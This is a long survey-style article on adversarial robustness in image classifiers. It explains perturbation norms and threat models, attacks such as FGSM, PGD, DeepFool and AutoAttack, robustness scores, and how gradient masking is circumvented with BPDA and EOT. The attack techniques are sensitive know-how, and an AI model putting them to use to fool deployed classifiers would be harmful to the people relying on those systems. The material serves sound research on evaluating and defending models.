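# Adversarial robustness as a measure of training progress and safety in image classifiers

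## Adversarial perturbations and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, although the right one still applies. In the usual illustration, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then mislabels it after an attacker adds a faint computed pattern. The two pictures can look identical to a person, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that small, deliberate changes do not alter its labels. Researchers have studied adversarial robustness in deep neural networks since 2013, and much of their work tries to measure it, either by the size of the change that causes an error or by the share of images still labeled correctly after a change of fixed size. They disagree about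 what these measurements show about how well a classifier has learned and how safe it is to use.

### How an image classifier works

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue). Each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn this list into one score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. In a neural network, the function is a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function.

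Training sets the weights. For each labelled image in a training set, the software computes a loss, L, which is small when the right class gets a high score and large otherwise. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which has one slope per weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training commonly takes dozens of epochs. Developers set aside other images as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

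An image made of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. An adversarial example is a point close to a real image but just over the boundary, on the wrong side. To find one, an attacker can adapt the method used in training, holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels instead. The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

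Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 numbers), in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which researchers most often use with 1,000 classes.

### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers predate interest in deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work on them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Researchers later came to think that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could conceive got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they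 attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli judge that explanation wrong because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool a nonlinear one.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), describes a better attack. The classifier computes a score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input and looks for the lowest g(x) within a fixed distance of it. Each step moves in the direction that lowers g(x) fastest, and if a step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves back to its edge. On PDF malware, adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a single flat boundary. The team also tested the attack on MNIST,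 changing the image by a total of 5,000 grey levels across its 784 pixels, about as much as turning twenty pixels from black to white. The classifier reliably classified the altered "3" as a "7", though to the eye it only weakly resembled one.

Neural networks appeared much more robust in the PDF tests, but mostly because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. The attack's gradient descent had too little slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the attack crossed the boundary far more often.

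Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the same phenomenon with no attacker in mind. They wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and so they looked for the smallest change r that alters an image's label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x),$$

where f(x) is the label and x + r must still be a valid image. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the answer with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see substantial changes to the object or its background. What came back was almost imperceptible. In one case, which the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces, the network AlexNet takes a dog for an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an altered image often fooled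 networks other than the one they had computed it for, including networks with a different architecture or different training images.

### Linearity and the fast gradient sign method

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse, that the networks are too linear, and the argument is easiest to follow for a classifier that is linear throughout. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Suppose an attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε. The way to raise the total most is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, so the perturbation is η = ε·sign(w). Every pixel then contributes ε times the size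 of its weight:

$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

If the weights have average size m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of pixel values n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 images (n = 3,072) has weights all of size m = 0.01, and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one pixel value by ε shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them so that their effects add up shifts it by 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the sign of each change is random, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller. A classifier can therefore be stable under random noise and still be very vulnerable to a computed perturbation.

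Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case by training logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% at ε = 0.25. This ε allows each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its full range, but nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

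A deep network is not linear. Close to any given image, though, its loss is approximately so:

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x L(x),$$

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient now plays the part that w played above, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

The method needs only one gradient computation, whereas L-BFGS needs a long search. At ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network (a deep network built from linear pieces) mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. It also changed the label that Google's deep network GoogLeNet gave an ImageNet photograph, using an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store.

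The linear view also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer. If the direction of the change matters rather than its exact endpoint, and if networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, then a change that fools one network should often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two shallower models on images computed against the maxout network. When the maxout network and a purely linear classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear.

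None of this proves that linearity is the cause. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Read strictly, the linearity explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more creases than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. It certainly rules out the strict reading, but not the looser claim that the slope at the image remains accurate enough over a distance of ε for thousands of small effects to add up, since an attack that relies on exactly this succeeds so often. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists rival explanations, including the proposal that networks rely on patterns that predict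 the label well in the data but mean nothing to people.

### Norms and budgets

The three founding papers measured the size of a change differently. In their digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and Goodfellow and colleagues limited how much each pixel value could change. These measures are norms, and a fourth norm counts the pixels that changed.

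| Norm | What it measures | What the change looks like |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change, by any amount | a few pixels with new colours, the rest untouched |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the sizes of all changes | scattered specks, like salt and pepper |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | a slight blur over the whole image |
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one value | a faint, even film of noise |

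Even ℓ0 perturbations can be very small. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reports that a few random attempts at changing a single pixel are often enough to cause a misclassification in low-resolution images, and that changing a random set of about fifty pixels has the same effect in larger ones.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all three colour values of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255. A value of 128 may end anywhere from 120 to 136, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range.

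A perturbation budget means little unless the norm is specified. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of size 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in all three. The first perturbation is smaller in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ1, so a classifier that withstands one kind of change need not withstand the other. These norms are also crude proxies for whether the correct label still applies. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can change thousands of values substantially.

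### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for stating a threat model even when nobody expects a real attacker, because without one, a claim of robustness would be either impossible to disprove or disproved by any experiment. A threat model also specifies the attacker's goal. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier C gives any wrong label, C(x') ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when C gives the wrong label the attacker chose, C(x') = y*.

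*Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) describes the two extremes of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker can observe only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker also has the classifier's weights, internal activations and gradients, and so can run the fast gradient sign method directly. Intermediate cases are called gray-box.

Restricting an attacker to black-box access offers limited protection, because the attacker can train a substitute classifier, compute adversarial examples against it, and rely on them transferring to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 PDF files, and their attack evaded the real detectors almost as often as one with full knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore argues that a convincing threat model should grant the attacker at least knowledge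 of the architecture and training algorithm, and query access to the classifier.

Researchers usually measure robustness with white-box access, even though few real attackers have it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence's robustness. When the attacker has less access, the score depends partly on what the attacker doesn't know about the classifier, as well as on how robust the classifier is.

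### Three questions about the scores

The studies of robustness scores address three questions: whether the scores reliably measure a classifier's vulnerability, whether they track training progress, and whether developers should train on adversarial examples.

The PDF detectors show why reliability comes first. An attack may fail because the classifier is robust or because it was the wrong attack, and the 0.025% success rate that Šrndić and Laskov reported is consistent with either explanation.

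Training progress can mean the progress of a single network from its first epoch to its last, or the progress of the field as researchers build more accurate networks. A score could track one and miss the other, and the founding papers contain a hint about each. Szegedy and colleagues listed, for several finished MNIST classifiers, the average size of the smallest change that caused an error. The least accurate classifier needed the largest change, which runs against the idea that better classifiers are harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues followed single networks through training. At one point the error on held-out images had gone flat while the error on adversarial versions of those images was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. But these networks were already learning from adversarial examples, so the training was directly trying to reduce that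 error. The result doesn't show whether adversarial error would be as useful for tracking a network that trains only on unaltered images.

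## Turning attacks into a robustness score

An attack on an image either produces an altered version that the classifier mislabels, at some distance from the original, or fails. A robustness score summarizes these outcomes over a test set in one number. Researchers mostly use robust accuracy and the mean input margin.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that stay correctly labelled under every change within a budget ε. The input margin of an image is the distance from it to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes, and the mean input margin averages this distance over the test set. Both scores come from the same list of distances. Write d(x) for the margin of image x, and give margin zero to any image that the classifier already mislabels. For N images,

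$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}[d(x) > \varepsilon], \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x d(x),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the margin exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. Plotting ρ(ε) against ε gives the robustness curve. It starts at the clean accuracy and can never rise, because an attacker with a larger budget may still make any of the smaller changes.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measure the distance to the decision boundary from every image, including mislabelled ones, instead of giving those a margin of zero. A badly mislabelled image can then have a large margin, so their mean margins are not comparable with means that count mislabelled images as zero.

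### Ten images, two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label the same ten images, and suppose we know every margin exactly. Distances are in units of 1/255.

| Classifier | Margins of the ten images | Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | Robust accuracy at ε = 12 | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 50% | 0% | 7.2 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 40% | 40% | 7.7 |

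Classifiers A and B both have a clean accuracy of 90%. Under attack at ε = 8, A still classifies five images correctly and B classifies four, so A scores higher. At ε = 12, A classifies none correctly, while B still classifies the same four. B also has the higher mean.

Both rankings are valid. B is very robust on four images and barely robust on the other six. An attack with a budget of 5 reduces B's accuracy to 40% but leaves A's at its full 90%. The two robustness curves cross at ε = 9, so the choice of which single number to report determines which model ranks higher.

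### What a failed attack proves

Mickisch and colleagues call calculating a deep network's exact margins intractable, so researchers use the distance that an attack finds instead. If an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 7, the margin is at most 7. If it finds none within ε = 8, it may have missed one. Attacks can therefore overestimate robust accuracy and the mean margin, but never underestimate them. A lower bound requires a proof, which is the basis of certified accuracy.

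The error can be large. Suppose an attack on classifier A always finds distances 1.5 times the true margins. The 6s become 9s, so all nine correctly labelled images seem to survive ε = 8, and A's measured robust accuracy is 90% instead of the true 50%. If the same attack is exact on B, A's mean margin is measured as 10.8 and B's as 7.7, which reverses their true ranking. Using the same attack on every classifier therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the attack may be weak on one and strong on another.

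### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed an attack specifically to estimate margins. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier's margin has an exact formula. With two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to it runs along w:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

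For a two-pixel image with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, the length of w is 5, so the margin is 10/5 = 2. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6).

With more than two classes there is a boundary for each rival class. The distance to each is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weights, and the smallest of these distances is the margin. A deep network has no such formula, so DeepFool applies the linear one repeatedly:

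1. At the current image, compute each class's score and its gradient with respect to the pixels, and treat the network as a linear classifier with those slopes.
2. Compute the distance to every rival class's boundary in this linear version, and choose the nearest.
3. Move the image onto that boundary.
4. If the real network still gives the original label, repeat from the new position.

The perturbation r(x) is the sum of the moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen it by 2% to push the image over the boundary. The search usually takes fewer than three rounds, but it is greedy, so it isn't guaranteed to find the closest boundary.

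The score is the mean over the test set of ‖r(x)‖₂/‖x‖₂, the size of the perturbation r(x) relative to the image x. A score of 0.2 means that the perturbations are, on average, a fifth as long as the images. For one small convolutional network on MNIST, the score was 0.20 with DeepFool, 0.25 with the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 with the fast gradient sign method. Because the network was the same each time, at least two of these scores overstate its robustness. The fast gradient sign score is higher partly because that test used one ε for all images, the smallest at which 90% of them were misclassified, so many images were changed more than necessary. DeepFool took about 110 milliseconds per image, and L-BFGS took more than four seconds.

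A poor attack can also reverse a comparison. On ImageNet, CaffeNet appeared more robust than GoogLeNet when scored with DeepFool (0.0027 against 0.0019), but less robust when scored with the fast gradient sign method (0.035 against 0.047). The same can happen when comparing two stages of one network's training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on images from the fast gradient sign method and scored it as they went. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness at the first extra epoch. The fast gradient sign method missed this loss and then overstated the later effect of the training.

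DeepFool sometimes finds no small perturbation. Leaving such images out could bias the mean, probably downwards, since they may well be the hardest to attack. Mickisch and colleagues instead add random noise to the image and rerun DeepFool until it succeeds.

### Projected gradient descent

DeepFool searches for the shortest distance to an error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the budget as given and searches inside it for the point with the highest loss. It has the same skeleton as the attack that Biggio and colleagues used on PDF files, a sequence of gradient steps with a return to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

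$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\right)\right),$$

where η is the step size and P is the projection, which moves any pixel value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it. For a pixel value of 128 and a budget of 8, the attack starts at a random permitted value, say 131. If the loss keeps rising with this pixel and the step size is 2, the value goes to 133, then 135, then 137, which the projection cuts back to the limit of 136. All the other pixels move at the same time.

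The loss can have many peaks inside the permitted region, and a run may climb a low one that does not change the label. The attacker can therefore restart from other random points, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. The share of images that pass this test estimates robust accuracy at that ε. To plot robust accuracy against ε with PGD, a tester has to repeat the procedure at each ε. A DeepFool-style attack returns a distance for every image, so a single pass over the images gives the whole curve.

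PGD became the most popular white-box attack, but the tester must choose its settings, and bad choices make a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the result depends heavily on the step size and that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations. An attack with 1,000 iterations may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 50.

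Croce and Hein traced another failure to the loss, which is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the right class. Suppose its scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is right. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change the label, but it brings p so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, a defect in which attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry in the gradients of a published CIFAR-10 defence was zero, so PGD was ineffective. When they divided the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the labels, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

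### AutoAttack

To remove these choices, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, their version of PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the permitted region, and can halve them at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57 and so on, getting closer together towards the end. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

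They also replaced the cross-entropy loss in one of the two with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For the right class y, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest scores,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Scores of 500, 300 and 100 also give −0.5, so rescaling the scores can no longer make the gradient vanish.

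The four parts are:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss**, a single run.
2. **Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss**, nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. **FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. Like DeepFool, it looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary.
4. **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the classifier.

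Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it (*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, 2024). An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Changing the loss lowered measured robust accuracy more than automating the step size did. Across 43 defences trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard PGD setting with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein then ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 published classifiers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in almost every case, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the classifiers.

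AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, and it overestimates the robustness of some defences. Still, it made scores from different papers comparable, and the public ranking RobustBench uses it at one fixed ε per norm. The problem of the two classifiers above remains, because even a perfect attack at ε = 8 would not show how a classifier performs at ε = 12.

### Scoring the whole curve

An obvious remedy is to score the area under the robustness curve, which equals the mean margin when the curve is complete. Each of the N images adds 1/N to the curve's height from zero up to its own margin d(x), so it contributes d(x)/N to the area, and these contributions sum to the mean. An area score therefore differs from the mean margin only in the perturbation size at which the area is cut off and the number it is divided by.

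In the ten-image example, the area up to ε = 10 is 7.2 for A and 5.5 for B. Up to ε = 17, it is 7.2 for A and 7.7 for B. A leads for any end point between 1 and about 14. Using the area avoids choosing a single ε but still requires choosing an interval, and that choice can change whether A or B leads.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to compare MNIST classifiers with CIFAR-10 classifiers. The former reached a clean accuracy of about 99% and the latter about 80%, so the MNIST curves started higher and would have had more area for that reason alone. They therefore divided by the accuracy at the start of the interval, as well as by its length:

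$$R = \frac{1}{\rho(\varepsilon_0)(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)} \int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

A score of 1 means the attack never lowered the accuracy. By this measure the MNIST networks were still more robust, across three architectures with 20 training runs each. But the division hides how accurate the classifier is, which a user needs to know. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" is right 10% of the time at any ε, and it gets a perfect R of 1. Kunhardt and colleagues also warn that the formula is misleading for comparing a dataset that has two classes with one that has ten, because guessing gives a different accuracy on each.

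These curves come from the one-step fast gradient sign method, and some of the CIFAR-10 curves turn upwards at large ε. True robust accuracy cannot increase with ε, so a rise in any published curve is a warning that the attack missed adversarial examples it had already found at a smaller budget.

#### Adversarial hypervolume

Robust accuracy counts an image the same whether the classifier barely keeps the right label under attack or keeps it with high confidence. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) propose the adversarial hypervolume, which is the area under the curve of the classifier's remaining confidence against perturbation size. To estimate it, they divide the perturbation budget into ten equal levels and use an attack at each level to push confidence in the right class as low as possible. With m classes and probability p for the right one, confidence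 is (log m + log p)/log m, with negative values set to zero. It is 1 when p = 1 and falls to 0 when p is no better than a uniform guess.

On CIFAR-10, the hypervolume mostly agreed with robust accuracy. But under ℓ∞ at 8/255, one defence had a higher robust accuracy than another (72.35% against 60.27%) and a lower hypervolume (0.7019 against 0.7502). Guo and colleagues suggest that the first is less confident overall, perhaps because it is more cautious. That is plausible, but it means the hypervolume needs careful interpretation, because it depends on confidence as well as on correct labels. An image with a probability of 0.3 for the right class and 0.4 for a wrong one is mislabelled, yet it adds about 0.48 to the curve at that level. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a constant also changes its confidence, and hence its hypervolume, without changing any labels. The mismatch between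 the two defences remained when the team tried a version that gives no credit to mislabelled images.

#### Weighting images by difficulty

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, object to the mean margin for another reason, namely that it depends on which images are in the test set. Even a perfect classifier has small margins on ambiguous images, because these really do lie near the border between two classes. They therefore divide each margin by a measure of how easy the image is:

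$$R_\nu = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \frac{d(x)}{g(\ell(x))}, \qquad g(\ell) = -\log(e^{\ell} - 1),$$

where ℓ(x) is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. Since ℓ = −log p, the function g is simply log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the right class. For logistic regression with two classes, the log-odds of a correctly labelled image equal its margin times the length of the weight vector. The ratio is then the same for every such image, easy or hard.

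For deep networks the relation holds only roughly. Giraudon and colleagues tested how much the score depends on the sample by splitting 100 images into the 50 easiest and the 50 hardest and scoring each half. They then divided the difference between the two scores by their sum. For a CIFAR-10 network, the result was 0.44 with the plain mean and 0.12 with the weighted score. For an MNIST network, it was 0.38 with the plain mean and 0.08 with the weighted score.

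They then compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one on 60 images. The plain mean rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the weighted score from 0.25 to 1.49. Both scores rank the adversarially trained network as more robust, but the weighted score rose about sixfold and the mean about threefold. The weighted score probably rose more because the adversarially trained network is also less confident, which shrinks the denominator. With more than two classes, a correct label can have a probability below one half, which makes its log-odds negative.

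A bigger worry is that the distances may be much too long. Giraudon and colleagues describe a search that tries up to 5,000 random directions at a given radius and halves the radius whenever one of them changes the label. For a linear classifier on images with 3,072 values, the best of 5,000 random directions shifts the score only about a fifteenth as much as the computed worst direction, so the distances would be about fifteen times too long. The comparison between the two networks may still hold, but the absolute values don't estimate the smallest change an attacker would need.

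### Attack ensembles with a query budget

The most elaborate proposal so far, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), combines full curves with a check on attack strength. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like DeepFool, look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For each image, it keeps the shortest distance that any attack in a large pool finds. The curve built from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robustness that the pool can produce.

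Running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, so they look for a selection that needs less and comes close to the same result. They measure compute in queries, where one query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. The algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step it adds an attack or extends one already chosen, picking the option that closes the gap to the frontier the most per extra query, until the budget runs out. They recorded the selection at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so a tester can stop early or continue from where a shorter test ended.

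Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. Measured by closeness to the frontier over the whole curve, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. They pieced together AutoAttack's curve from about ten values of ε, which may slightly understate its performance. At the standard ε, however, the ensemble was at least as strong on all 13 under ℓ2 but on only 5 under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack led by 0.2 points on average. As they acknowledge, the pool contains only attacks that use gradients, so it does not fairly test defences that mask them, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

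#### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences, they build a second frontier from the largest distance that any defence in the comparison achieved on each image, as if one could always pick the best classifier for that image. A defence's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this defence frontier. In the ten-image example, with the images in the order listed, the frontier distances are 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9, 14, 15, 16 and 17, with a mean of 9.7. A scores 7.2/9.7, or 74%, and B scores 79%.

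B ranks first again, as it did on the mean margin. The areas extend to the largest distance that any defence achieved, so each equals the defence's mean distance, and every defence has the same denominator. The DOI therefore ranks defences exactly as the mean margin would, with mislabelled images counted as zero. It adds better distances and a common scale, but, as with the mean, a few very secure images can make up for many fragile ones. Scionis and colleagues say much the same of area scores in general, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

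Their evidence against a single ε is still strong. They ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places across that range, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. Some of this movement is expected, because the order at very small budgets is close to that of clean accuracy, and the 20 CIFAR-10 defences include some trained against quite different norms. But the order also changes among the top defences. Under ℓ∞ at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a classifier by Cui and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 67.8% against AutoAttack, and one by Gowal and colleagues had 66.5%. On the DOI, the Gowal classifier came first with 87.7%, and the Cui classifier had 83.8%.

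Because more queries can only lower a curve, Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for developers. If a new defence scores lower after 4,000 queries than an established one does after all 12,000, the developer can stop the test, since the new defence's score cannot rise. This settles the comparison only for that ensemble of attacks, as others might lower the established defence's score more.

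### What a report of a score must state

A robustness score needs to be reported with its norm and perturbation budget ε, because the same classifier can score very differently when these change. The Gowal classifier, for example, has a robust accuracy of 66.5% under ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255, but 9.1% under ℓ1 at ε = 12. When no particular budget is at issue, the full curve of robust accuracy against ε is better than any single point on it.

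The report should name the attack and give its compute, preferably in queries per image, along with the number of restarts. Without these details, a reader cannot tell how much of the score is due to the attack. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, one ImageNet defence had a robust accuracy of 20.3% against AutoAttack under ℓ2 at ε = 3, but 16.8% against the 4,000-query ensemble and 15.5% against the 12,000-query one.

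Attacks are slow, so testers often use only a sample of images, and a smaller sample gives a less precise score. At a true robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and about 0.5 with 10,000. The Cui classifier's 1.3-point lead at 8/255 amounts to 13 images in 1,000. Both classifiers were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than two separate samples would, but the lead is still small for a ranking.

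Robust accuracy should be reported alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images the classifier gets right, because robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much the attack reduced performance. A robust accuracy of 50% could mean that the attack lowered accuracy from 95%, or only from 55%.

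## Checking a score with stronger attacks and with proofs

Testers have two ways to check how far an attack has overestimated robust accuracy. They can design an adaptive attack, which is built for the particular defence under test. Such attacks have often lowered published scores by tens of percentage points. Testers can also prove that certain images have no adversarial example within the budget, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds for any future attack.

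### Gradient masking and its signs

Many of the large corrections are due to gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of gradient masking that a defence's design can cause, and a way to get around each.

The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and nudging it to 0.44 changes nothing, so the slope is zero and PGD has nowhere to go. Yet an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move the pixel to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5. The classifier then sees a change three times the size of the budget. To find such changes, the attacker runs the image through the real defence but computes the gradient as if the rounding step g were absent:

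$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}.$$

This works because the rounded image is close to the original, so the classifier's gradient at the rounded image is still a reasonable guide to how to change the original. The general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replaces any part that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. The approximation makes each attack step slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps.

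A defence may also transform its input at random, for instance by adding noise. A gradient computed once then reflects a single random draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n draws t₁, …, tₙ:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The last form arises when a defence runs a computation many times in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. If each of 50 rounds halves the slope, the slope at the pixels is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original. The attacker avoids differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

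Someone who doesn't know a defence well enough to spot these features can still look for symptoms. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker knows strictly more.
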